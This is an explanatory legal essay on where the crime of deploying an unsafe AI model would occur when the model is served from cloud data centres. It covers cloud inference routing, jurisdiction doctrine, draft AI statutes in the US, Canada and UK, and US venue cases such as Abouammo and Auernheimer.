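# Where the crime of deploying an unsafe AI model occurs when the model is served from the cloud

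## Where a served AI model is, and what the law asks about place

The *locus delicti* is the legal location of a crime. Courts need it to decide whether their country's criminal law covers an act and, often, which court may hold the trial. In a burglary, it is the house. When a company supplies an AI model over the internet, there may be half a dozen possible locations on several continents, because the people who build the model, the people who approve its release, the machines that run it and the people who use it are seldom in the same place.

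Legislators have begun to draft laws that would make it a crime to supply a dangerous AI model. A prosecutor who brought a charge under such a law would have to say where the crime happened. That requires some knowledge of how a model reaches its users and how criminal lawyers think about territory.

### From the training cluster to the user

A developer trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day) on a cluster of many thousands of specialised chips wired together, usually at one site or a few. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. The weights are a file that staff can copy to another building or continent while the original stays where it was.

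After a model is trained and before the public can use it, staff test it, executives look at the results, and someone approves the release. Nothing physical happens to the model at that moment. Engineers load copies of the weights onto machines in several cloud regions, each of which is a group of data centres in one area. They also open the API gateway. An API is the channel through which a customer's software communicates with the provider's, and the gateway is the program that receives each request, checks the customer's account and passes the request to a machine with spare capacity. That machine computes the answer, which is called inference, and the answer travels back to the user. The serving location is the data centre where inference happens.

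Users often have little say over where a model is served. Under the *Data residency* settings of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, customers can choose "global", the default, which lets inference run in any available geography, or "us", which keeps it in the United States at 1.1 times the standard price. On Anthropic's own API, they cannot choose another country, such as Ireland, or a particular state, such as Virginia. The reply includes a field that indicates where inference ran, so some record exists afterwards. Google Cloud warns customers who send requests to its global address that they "can't control or know which region" will process them, though it also sells addresses tied to one country or to the European Union. Microsoft's "global" deployments may process a request in any of its regions that hold the model, while its "data zone" deployments stay within the United States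 or the EU.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from many developers through a service named Bedrock, and its documentation is the most explicit about where models run. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* distinguishes the source Region, from which the customer sends a request, from the destination Region, where a machine processes it. The destination can be a Region that the customer never enabled. Even if a setting keeps requests within the United States, the model may run in any of several states. For one older Claude model, a request sent from Ohio can go to Virginia, Ohio or Oregon, and the service picks among them for performance. If the crime happened wherever the model ran, the state where it happened would depend on which Region had spare capacity at the time.

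According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, a request is logged and priced in the source Region, where it began, even when a machine on another continent processes it. An investigator would therefore find the log in the source Region, which may be far from where the model ran. When the system checks permission for a worldwide request, it sets the model's Region to "unspecified". Worldwide routing also costs about 10% less than routing within one geography, so customers have a financial reason not to care where the model runs.

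The developer may not operate the copy of the model that users reach. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon deploys each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. Under that arrangement, Amazon runs the model in Dublin or Oregon, and the developer's own act is handing over the copy.

Providers have far more control over where their customers are than customers have over where the machines are. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries in which it supports its API and may block or suspend an account that uses it from anywhere else. Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Companies from places it does not serve, including China, kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) Anthropic excluded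 any business more than 50% owned by companies from such places, wherever it operates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that a clarification that took effect on 12 November 2026 covers place of incorporation, headquarters, majority ownership and control. Some companies get around these restrictions, as the subsidiaries show, but the restrictions still make it hard for a provider to argue that it serves customers in Paris unintentionally.

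Such filtering has limits. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide that same day because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes why a nationality rule was impractical on a cloud service that many customers share. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The speed of the withdrawal matters for the question of place because the copies were in many data centres, yet one company's decision was enough to withdraw the models from all users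 at once.

### The example company

The example company is a hypothetical developer with headquarters in San Francisco that runs its model itself on rented machines. The model failed a safety test that the law required, but the company released it anyway. Nobody has been hurt yet.

| Place | What happens there | Why a prosecutor might put the crime there |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Executives approve the release | Someone there chose to deploy the model |
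| Texas | Engineers train the model | The unsafe model came into being there |
| Virginia | A data centre runs the model | The model operates there |
| Ireland | A data centre runs the model | The model operates there |
| New York | Users send requests and read answers | The company supplies the model there |
| Paris | Users send requests and read answers | The company supplies the model there |
| Seoul | Users send requests and read answers | The company supplies the model there |

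The places where people use the model do not always match the places where it runs. A request from Paris may go to Ireland, or to Virginia when the Irish machines are busy, in which case no computer in Europe runs the model for that request. Seoul has users but no serving location. Texas, where the model was trained, has neither, and its claim to jurisdiction looks weak because a company that trains an unsafe model but never makes it available has not deployed anything.

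### Whose law, which courtroom, whose police

Clough (2010), in *Jurisdiction*, a chapter of a textbook on computer crime, divides jurisdiction into the power to make law for the conduct, the power of the courts to hear the case, and the power to enforce the law. International lawyers call the first of these prescriptive jurisdiction, and it determines whose criminal code applies. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to search, arrest or compel, and it normally ends at the state's own border unless the other state consents.

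Venue is the court district within a country or state where a criminal trial may take place. The United States divides its federal courts into districts, so a case against the example company could clearly fall under American law and still be filed in the wrong district.

These questions can have different answers on the same facts. Suppose South Korea had a statute that covered the company's service to users in Seoul. Korean prosecutors would have a law to charge under and could arrest an executive who landed at Incheon airport, but they could not search the San Francisco office without American consent. Irish police could search the Irish data centre with a warrant, but they would find only servers there, not the people who made the decisions. A federal judge in Texas might agree that the company had broken American law and still rule that the trial belonged in California.

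*Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), by a working group of European and Chinese lawyers, describes how investigators obtain evidence stored abroad by ordering a cloud company within their own territory to produce it. It is unsettled whether such an order counts as enforcement on foreign territory, and the group thinks it may be too early to speak of a new customary rule.

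### The parts of a crime

Lawyers break an offence into elements, the things a prosecutor must prove. These can be conduct, circumstances or results. In many countries, for example, it is a crime to drive on a public road with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. The driving is the conduct element, an act the defendant performs. The public road and the alcohol level are circumstance elements, facts that must exist for the driving to be criminal. The offence has no result element, so a drunk driver who gets home safely is still guilty. Where the law also has a more serious offence of killing someone while driving drunk, the death is a result element of that offence.

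This distinction affects where an offence occurs. Someone who drinks in a bar in Nevada and then drives over the alcohol limit in California commits the offence in California, because that is where they drove. US federal courts similarly decide venue by looking first at where the conduct took place.

On the simplest drafting, a crime of deploying an unsafe model has deployment as its conduct element and the failed safety test as its circumstance element. It needs no result, so it is an endangerment offence, a crime of creating a risk, and is complete even if no harm follows. The example company is like the drunk driver who got home, and Texas is like the bar.

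### The shot across the border

The standard illustration of territorial jurisdiction is a man who fires a rifle across a border and kills a woman in the next country. The country where he fired may prosecute because the crime began there; this is subjective territoriality. The country where she died may also prosecute, under objective territoriality, which gives a state power over an act begun abroad when an element of the crime is completed on its soil. Here that element is the death, which is the result element of homicide.

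If the gunman and his victim are both in his country, no element of the homicide occurs across the border, even if she owned the largest employer in a town there and it closes after her death. A government that claims jurisdiction because of the town's loss relies on the effects doctrine, under which a state applies its law to conduct abroad because of consequences at home. Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish this doctrine from jurisdiction based on a constituent element of the crime occurring in the state's territory, and note that scholars sometimes conflate the two. States broadly accept the effects doctrine in competition and securities law. Outside economic matters it is contested, partly because there is no agreed threshold for how large an effect must be, and almost anything online can be said to affect almost anything else.

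The leading judgment on these powers is the 1927 *Lotus* case. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey had broken no rule of international law by trying a French ship's officer after his steamer collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. The Court reasoned that states may apply their law to acts abroad unless a rule forbids it, but may not exercise power on another state's territory unless a rule allows it. The bar on exercising power abroad still stands. But as van Benthem and colleagues read the practice, a state that wants to regulate foreigners' conduct abroad must now show a basis in treaty or custom, and usually a real link with the conduct.

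Nationality can also provide the link. States may regulate their own nationals abroad, so the United States could apply its law to an American company and American executives even if every machine were in Ireland. That would answer the international objection but would not solve the venue problem. Some states also claim jurisdiction over acts that injure their nationals, but France and South Korea could not rely on this while no one has been injured. Customary international law does not rank the claims when several states have one.

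### Why hacking and fraud are easier to place

Hacking and fraud affect a computer or a person in a particular place, and national cybercrime laws build on this. They determine jurisdiction mainly by the location of offenders, victims and impacts, according to *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires each member to cover offences committed in its territory, but UNODC cites two legal scholars, Brenner and Koops, who point out that it is not simple to say when an online offence meets that description. Even so, the location of a victim or a damaged computer usually gives the court a starting point.

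Lawyers who apply these rules to the cloud rely even more on results. Van Benthem and colleagues see growing emphasis on objective territoriality, which bases jurisdiction on where a crime's results occur. This is understandable, because a provider can split processing among servers in several countries, which makes the place of the conduct hard to find, or move it to wherever the law is mildest. The country that hosts the server may also have little stake in what happens on it, while the country where the results appear can identify and prove them. But the doctrine that works best for cloud services therefore depends on a result, and the proposed crime is an endangerment offence, which has no result element.

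Suppose the bullet in the rifle example crosses the border and hits a tree, and nobody notices. The second country has no homicide to prosecute. If the charge is recklessly firing a gun, the offence was complete when the man pulled the trigger, so all of it occurred in his own country.

A French prosecutor could respond that the model is accessible in France. Van Benthem and colleagues list the mere accessibility of a website among the results that can be a basis for jurisdiction online. If the legislature defines the crime as making an unsafe model available to users, then the model's availability in Paris is arguably part of the crime, and France could claim jurisdiction without an injury. If the crime is instead approving or releasing such a model, the place of the conduct is more likely San Francisco. The effects doctrine helps the prosecutor less, because although some states apply it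 to intended effects that never occur, the example company does not intend anyone to be hurt.

In *R v Sheppard* (2010), which involved a website and no injury, the UK's Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two British residents for posting racially inflammatory material on a site whose server was in the United States, as UNODC recounts. The defendants lived in Britain, however, while the example company has no decision-maker in Paris or Seoul. The case is therefore stronger evidence against using the server's location to decide where the crime occurred than it is for using the audience's location.

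Some legislatures base jurisdiction on where the computer is. Tanzania's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 covers anyone, of any nationality, who commits an offence using a computer system located in Tanzania. A similar Irish statute would cover every request that the example company answers from Ireland, including one from Seoul, but would stop applying once the gateway sent the traffic to Virginia.

The last difficulty is timing. Some fraud laws require no loss, so the crime can be complete before anyone hands over money, but even then the swindler has usually aimed the lie at someone in a particular place. The crime of deploying an unsafe model could be complete when the gateway opens. At that point the executives are in San Francisco, the weights are in Virginia and Ireland, and no one in New York, Paris or Seoul has yet used the model. The crime would occur in those last three cities only if the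 statute treats the offer of the service as reaching them from the outset, or treats deployment as a continuing offence, which lasts as long as the model stays available and can be prosecuted in any place it touches.

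## Crimes already drafted for supplying a dangerous AI model

To locate an offence, a court starts with its verb, which identifies the act the prosecution must prove. A law against training a dangerous model would put the example company's crime in Texas, and a law against running one would put it in Virginia and Ireland. Legislators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have drafted offences using several different verbs. Only one of these drafts has become law, and it covers a much narrower kind of system than the example company's.

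Two of the others are bills before the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate the most powerful systems. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 and had not been debated on the floor by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass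 first.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have made it an offence to make an AI system available if serious harm resulted. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

The UK has one draft and one enacted offence. The draft is in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law without government support. The enacted offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, is section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the Act would take effect, but in late August the government's legislation website still labelled section 72 "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

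| Draft | Status | Forbidden acts | Words about territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bill, not law | Develop, deploy | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Bill, not law | Deploy without complying with the evaluation rules | "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada) | Lapsed, never law | Make available for use, with serious harm resulting | Left to the courts' general test |
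| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Bill, not law | Develop, deploy, operate | "within the United Kingdom", in the clause on the Act's purpose |
| Image-generator offence (UK) | Law, but not yet in force in late August 2026 | Make, adapt, possess, supply, offer to supply | Section 72 covers England and Wales |

### Developing

Texas had the weakest claim when the crime was deployment alone. It has one of the strongest under a law that also bans development, because the training run is then forbidden too. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, no person or entity could "develop or deploy" a superintelligent system. The act would also pause the development of less powerful but still advanced AI. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) explains that the pause would start at once and cover systems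 trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

If the example company trained a model above that threshold during the pause, it would have broken the law in Texas before anyone in San Francisco considered a release. San Francisco would still have a claim if the executives ordered the training run from there, but Virginia and Ireland would not, because no copy of the model had reached them. After the pause, a company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The company could then break the law at either stage, and in a different place each time.

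The penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses. An attempt can be complete before the model is finished, so a prosecutor might charge the company over a training run it abandoned halfway. The evidence would be in Texas and San Francisco, and no user would be a witness.

It is less clear whether the permanent ban would cover the company's model. The sponsors' summary covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might include models already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Stan describes the introduced bill's definition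 as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is harder to meet. But Casar has also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons or to deceive humans. If the safety test the model failed was about biological weapons, the company might be guilty even if its model was otherwise ordinary.

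A second definition in the summary covers systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The reference to the U.S. government does little to locate the crime. The system's ability is a circumstance element, and a model on a machine in Ireland could have that ability as easily as one in Virginia. The offence is complete even if nobody attacks the government, so a prosecutor could not place the crime in Washington on the ground that the intended victim is there.

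### Deploying

The sponsors' summary of the Sanders and Casar bill does not define "deploy". In ordinary speech, the word covers everything from the decision to launch a model to a customer's use of it. A legislature could define it more narrowly in at least two ways.

One option is to define deployment as release, which means letting the model out of the company's exclusive control and usually happens once. Suppose the example company's executives approve the release on Monday, an engineer opens the gateway on Tuesday, and the first New Yorker types a question on Wednesday. The release happened on Tuesday at the latest, and its obvious location is San Francisco, where the executives made the decision and gave the instruction. If the engineer who opened the gateway was working from Dublin, the defence might argue that the physical act happened in Ireland, although a court would probably give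 more weight to the executives who ordered it. Under this definition, New York is only where the consequences of a completed act appeared.

The other option is to define supplying a model as providing access to it, which is more like supplying electricity. The company provides access on Wednesday, when it accepts the New Yorker's request, and again every day that her account works. A prosecutor in New York can then argue that part of the conduct happened there, because nobody can provide access without someone to receive it. The defence would reply that the company does its part elsewhere, in the office that sets the access rules and on the machines that apply them. Both sides could cite Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. The company cut off users everywhere with one decision, which the defence could say suggests that it controls access from headquarters.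 The prosecutor could respond that the company was able to stop at any time, which suggests that providing access is a continuing act.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system, one trained with more than 10^26 operations, without complying with the evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million per day. A daily fine makes more sense if deployment continues for as long as the company serves the model than if it ends at launch, but this is an inference from the penalty, and a court would start with the bill's definition of "deploy". The word "fine" also doesn't settle whether the violation is a crime, because American law uses money penalties for civil wrongs too. This affects where a case could be heard, because the US Constitution's rules on the place of trial apply to crimes, while a civil case against the company would follow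 the ordinary rules for lawsuits.

The same bill applies to deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". American statutes often contain such words because Congress has no general power to punish crime and relies instead on its power over trade between states and with other countries. The example company would easily meet this condition. A New York customer who pays a California company for answers computed in Virginia is engaged in interstate commerce, and a Paris customer is engaged in foreign commerce, arguably even when the Irish machines answer. Because the phrase refers to the purpose of the deployment, the company could meet the condition on Tuesday, before its first customer arrives.

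The commerce condition establishes that Congress may regulate the conduct, but it does not help a court choose between California, Virginia and New York, because almost any launch of a commercial model in the United States would satisfy it. Under American food and drug law, the forbidden act is itself the introduction of a product into interstate commerce, so a court can ask where the product entered. A court applying "deploy for use in commerce" would still have to decide where the deployment occurred.

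### Making available, when harm follows

The Canadian draft, by contrast, would have punished a person for making an AI system available for use only if that use then caused serious harm, and only if the person had known such harm was likely or had been reckless about the risk. The example company would not have committed this offence, even if its executives were reckless when they ignored the failed test, because its model has injured no one.

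Suppose the company also has a user in Toronto who is seriously injured as a result of using the model. The injury is a result element of the offence, so Canada could rely on objective territoriality, as the country where the rifle victim died could. Because that element occurred in Toronto, a court would not have to decide whether "making available" happened in San Francisco, in a data centre or on the user's screen. The case is harder if the Toronto user relies on the model's advice to make something that injures someone in Buffalo, because the use was then in Canada, the injury was in New York State, and the company made the model available from California.

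Canadian courts have a test for crimes that are spread out in this way. In *Libman v The Queen* (1985), the defendant ran a telephone sales room in Toronto, whose staff persuaded people in the United States to buy nearly worthless shares in companies supposedly mining gold in Costa Rica. The buyers sent their money to Central America. Libman argued that the fraud took place abroad, where the victims were and the money went, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that he could be tried in Canada. Justice La Forest, who wrote the judgment, asked whether a significant portion of the activities that made up the offence took place in Canada, rather than looking for a single place where the fraud occurred. He said that a "real and substantial link" between the offence and the country was enough. A court applying the test considers all the relevant facts in Canada that give the country a legitimate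 interest in prosecuting, and then whether a prosecution would offend international comity, the respect that states owe to one another's authority.

The test suits cloud services because it does not require a court to locate the whole offence on one machine. If the example company's headquarters were in Toronto, *Libman* would be close to a direct precedent. The people who made the decisions would be in Canada, and it would not matter that the users were in New York and Paris or that the servers were in Ireland.

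The case is weaker support for prosecuting a foreign company whose only presence in Canada is its users. Libman, his staff and his telephones were all in Toronto and the victims were abroad, the reverse of the example company's arrangement. An injury in Canada would probably still supply the link, since it would be part of the offence and Canada has an obvious interest in protecting people on its soil. If no one were injured and the offence were merely making an unsafe model available, the prosecution would have to show that availability to users in Toronto was a significant portion of the offence. It could point to Canadian customers' accounts and payments, and the company's marketing to them. The defence would respond that the company approved, built and ran the model elsewhere.

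*Libman* also allows several countries to have a real and substantial link to the same offence, so a Canadian judge can use the test to find that Canada may prosecute, but not to rule out a prosecution in California.

Requiring harm makes the crime easier to locate, but the crime is not complete until harm occurs. A legislature that wants to punish an unsafe launch before anyone is injured therefore cannot use the Canadian formula. Without the harm requirement, the crime's location again depends on the verb that defines the prohibited act.

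### Operating, possessing and supplying

ControlAI's bill would prohibit the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligent systems. "Operation" points most clearly to the machines, because operating a model means running it, and the example company's model runs in Virginia and Ireland. Sobel seems to have had machines in mind too. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes his warning to Parliament of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

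A ban on operation alone would have the same limit as Tanzania's rule about computers on its soil. Ireland could prosecute under it only for the time when the Irish machines answered requests, and France, where no machines serve the model, would have a weak case. An American prosecutor could argue that the executives in San Francisco also operate the model because they decide when it runs, much as an airline operates a flight from its head office. The bill avoids part of this problem by banning deployment too.

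The British image-generator offence uses older verbs, familiar from the law on drugs and weapons. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a thing for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, and the offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom. The example company has not committed it, because the offence requires a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating the images and the company's model is general-purpose. Someone who retrained a copy of a general-purpose model for that purpose would commit the offence.

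The verbs could be reused in a broader law, but they are awkward to apply when the model stays in a data centre. Possession is simple if a man has an image generator on his laptop. If the example company had adapted such a model and kept it on a rented machine in London, the weights would be in London, but the people who controlled them would be in San Francisco. A prosecutor could argue for either place, since possession in criminal law usually depends on control as well as on where the object is. Possession, unlike operation, would also cover a copy that answered no requests.

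Supply is harder to fit to a cloud service. A drug dealer hands the drug to the buyer, but a customer of a hosted model receives only pictures or text, while the model stays on the server. The defence could therefore argue that the company supplied the generator's output, not the generator itself. A developer that gives Amazon a copy of its model to host, as happens on Bedrock, comes closer to supplying it in the ordinary sense. But the recipient is then Amazon, and the place of supply might be an Amazon data centre unknown to the final user.

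"Offer to supply" partly fills this gap, because an offer can be a crime even if nobody accepts it. A provider that offers London customers a dangerous model on a web page arguably makes the offer in London, before any request reaches a server. But if access to a hosted model is not supply, an offer of access is not an offer to supply. A legislature that wanted to cover cloud services would do better to mention access in the statute.

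The same Act contains a related offence for "nudification tools", which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. The government's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply them, but not possessing them. If that list is complete, a country where a copy is only stored could not prosecute under the nudification provision, though it could under the image-generator provision.

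The liability of a supplier outside the UK would depend largely on how English courts treat conduct that is partly abroad. In *Sheppard*, the case about racist material on an American server, the Court of Appeal asked whether a substantial measure of the activities making up the crime had taken place in England, a test similar to Canada's. The court held that it had, because the defendants had written, edited and uploaded their material in England.

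### Words that name the territory

A statute depends less on its verb if it states which links with the country are enough, but the drafts do little of this. The purpose clause of ControlAI's bill refers to preventing the development of superintelligence "within the United Kingdom", which fits a company that trains its model in Manchester but may not fit one that trains in Texas and has users in Manchester. For the rest of the world, the bill would require the British government to seek an international agreement. Sanders and Casar likewise want American policy to pursue agreements and export controls that would prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere. The sponsors would have less need of diplomacy if they expected their criminal penalties to apply to foreign developers, which suggests that both bills are mainly about conduct at home. This evidence is weak, because a government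 may want a treaty even when its criminal law applies abroad.

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The presumption would not help the example company much, since it made its decisions in San Francisco, but it would matter a great deal to a Korean developer that trained and released a model in Seoul and had American users. The developer could argue that it had done nothing in the United States if "deploy" meant release, but if the word meant providing access to users, American prosecutors could argue that part of the offence took place in New York.

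*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a proposal from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, instead suggests that a British frontier AI law cover any company whose systems might cause "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in the country. This is close to the effects doctrine, except that the effects only have to be possible. The example company could be covered even if its model had injured no one and had no British users, for instance if someone in Seoul could use the model to attack British computers.

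That breadth is also the main objection to the proposal. A sufficiently capable model could harm every country, and if every country adopted the clause, each could claim power over the same launch in San Francisco. The proposal warns against asserting too much power abroad. It would have Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and reserve direct action for emergencies. That policy is workable for a regulator, which can choose when to intervene, but a criminal offence has to be defined so that a company can tell in advance whether its conduct is a crime.

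Even a clear clause of this kind would settle only whose law applies. That might be enough in England, because the Crown Court can try a serious offence from anywhere in England and Wales. In the United States, the clause would not settle venue.

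## Abouammo and Auernheimer: federal trials follow the conduct

Two clauses of the US Constitution determine where a federal criminal trial takes place. Article III requires courts to hold the trial in the state where the crime happened. The Sixth Amendment gives the accused a jury from "the State and district wherein the crime shall have been committed". Districts are often smaller than states, so a prosecutor can choose the right state and still file in the wrong court. For example, San Francisco is in the Northern District of California and Los Angeles is in the Central District. Chin notes in *A tale of three districts* that the clauses seem to assume that a crime normally happens in a single place, an assumption that fits the example company poorly.

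The clauses protect defendants from trial in a remote place. The founders cared about this because Parliament had passed laws that let the Crown send colonists accused of treason to England for trial. The Crown never used those laws, but the Declaration of Independence lists "transporting us beyond Seas to be tried for pretended offences" among its grievances.

### How courts find the place

*Federal criminal venue after Abouammo* (Coleman, 2026) traces the Supreme Court's venue test through three decisions spanning half a century. In the first, *United States v. Anderson* (1946), a draft board in the Eastern District of Washington called up a man who reported to Fort Lewis in the Western District and refused to take the oath there unless the Army excused him from vaccination. The crime was the refusal, so the trial belonged in the Western District. Under *Anderson*, a court had to identify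 the nature of the crime and then find where the defendant committed the acts that constituted it.

In *United States v. Cabrales* (1998), prosecutors charged a woman in Missouri with laundering money from drug sales there, but the laundering took place entirely in Florida. The US Supreme Court held that Missouri was the wrong venue. Prosecutors had to prove that the money came from crime, but Cabrales had done nothing to it in Missouri. In the terms the Court adopted a year later, the money's criminal origin was a circumstance element, which cannot support venue.

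The example company's failed safety test plays the same role as the drug money. If a contractor ran the test in Boston, a prosecutor would have to prove what happened there, but could not bring the case in Boston just because the test took place there.

In the later decision, *United States v. Rodriguez-Moreno* (1999), Jacinto Rodriguez-Moreno and others held a man captive while they drove from Texas to New Jersey, New York and finally Maryland. Rodriguez-Moreno picked up a revolver and threatened to kill the man only after they reached Maryland. Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Rodriguez-Moreno with using or carrying a gun "during and in relation to" a crime of violence. The appeals court looked at the verbs in the statute and concluded that he could be tried on that charge only in Maryland. The US Supreme Court disagreed, with two justices dissenting. The prosecution had to prove the kidnapping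 as well as the use of the gun, so the kidnapping was also a conduct element, even though the statute mentioned it only in a prepositional phrase. A kidnapping lasts until the victim is free, and part of this one happened in New Jersey, so the trial could be held there.

A court therefore starts with the statute's verb but also has to check the rest of the provision for other acts the offence requires. For example, if an AI statute banned "deploying" a model "while operating it without a licence", venue could be proper where the defendant operated the model as well as where the defendant deployed it.

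Congress has put the rule for crimes in several places into the first paragraph of section 3237(a) of the federal criminal code. Prosecutors may bring an offence that began in one district and ended in another, or that took place in more than one, in any district where it was "begun, continued, or completed". This does not make every crime a travelling one. A court still has to identify the forbidden conduct and find some of it in the district where the prosecutor filed. The paragraph was no help to the government in *Cabrales*, because the laundering began, continued and ended in Florida. (The second paragraph has its own rule for offences that involve the mails or interstate transport.)

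### The false invoice

Ahmad Abouammo worked for Twitter in San Francisco, where he gave a high-level Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on the platform. The official wired him $300,000. Abouammo then moved to Seattle and started a consulting business. In October 2018 (the date in the Federalist Society's summary of the case), FBI agents based in San Francisco flew up to interview him at home. He told them that the money was for consulting and that he had an invoice on a computer upstairs. While they waited, he went up, created a fake invoice and emailed it to one of them. After returning to San Francisco, the agents checked the document's date and time data and discovered what he had done.

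Prosecutors in San Francisco charged Abouammo under a statute that makes it a crime to falsify a document with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. He argued that he could be tried only in Seattle. The trial judge disagreed, a jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. It reasoned that the intent requirement made the "contemplated effects" of the falsification part of the conduct. Because Abouammo had meant to obstruct an investigation in San Francisco, the court held that he could be tried there.

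The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision on 11 June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) starts from the only act the statute prohibits, which is falsifying the document. The crime is complete once someone does that with the required intent, even if he never sends the document to anyone. Abouammo did send his, and it ended up in California, but the government did not have to prove that to convict him, so where the document went could not determine the place of trial.

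Kagan then reasoned that intent does not change where the crime occurs. A person falsifies a document in the same place whether or not he does so knowingly, and whether or not he hopes to obstruct an investigation in another state. That hope is a state of mind, and the Court had never used a mental element to decide venue. Actual obstruction would have been different, and other federal laws do prohibit it, but this statute required no effect on any investigation, so any trouble the invoice caused in San Francisco was not an element of the crime.

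The opinion draws on *United States v. Johnson*, a 1944 case about a law against using the mail to send certain dentures into another state. The crime was complete when the sender mailed the dentures in Illinois, so the government could not try the case in Delaware, where they arrived, even though the sender meant them to reach another state.

The government also argued that the offence was "inchoate", a term for crimes such as attempt and conspiracy that are steps towards some other crime. On that view, a court could look at the conduct needed for the crime Abouammo was working towards, which would include emailing the invoice to a San Francisco agent. Kagan answered that the offence need not lead to another crime. As the government accepted, someone who falsifies a document with the required intent is guilty even if they then leave it in a drawer.

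Kagan also wrote that the government has to prove only the falsification, which makes the crime relatively easy to prove but narrows the government's choice of venue. A legislature would face the same trade-off if it created a deployment offence that required no injury.

The ruling's reach is disputed. Kagan called it "discrete" and narrow, because venue depends on the nature of the particular crime. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *SCOTUS Confines 1519 Venue for Document Falsification Charges* (2026), reads the reasoning more broadly, as covering any federal statute that prohibits one discrete act, requires only a specified intent and needs no actual result. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Venue for Falsification Charges* (2026) says important questions remain. The broader reading seems right for a statute that has only one act and requires no result, because Kagan's argument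 about intent isn't specific to documents. It's less useful for a statute whose prohibited conduct could span several acts or places.

### Auernheimer and the 4,500 people in New Jersey

Abouammo concerned one man in his house. The facts of the Third Circuit's *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014) are closer to those of a cloud service, because the people who acted, the computers and the people affected were in different places. Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T's servers, and Auernheimer gave the list to a reporter at the news website Gawker. Spitler was in San Francisco, Auernheimer was in Fayetteville, Arkansas, and the servers were in Dallas and Atlanta. About 4,500 of the addresses, or four per cent, belonged to New Jersey residents.

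A grand jury in Newark, New Jersey, indicted Auernheimer for conspiracy to break the federal computer crime law and for identity fraud. The trial judge accepted that neither man had been in New Jersey and that the servers were elsewhere, but let the case go ahead because the disclosure affected New Jersey residents and broke New Jersey law. The jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

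The appeals court vacated the conviction. The computer charge had two conduct elements, accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, and neither had happened in New Jersey. The government had used a New Jersey computer crime to raise this federal charge to a felony. That crime required someone to disclose the data, but the only disclosure was to a reporter outside the state. The identity fraud charge also failed because Auernheimer had not transferred, possessed or used anyone's identifying details in New Jersey.

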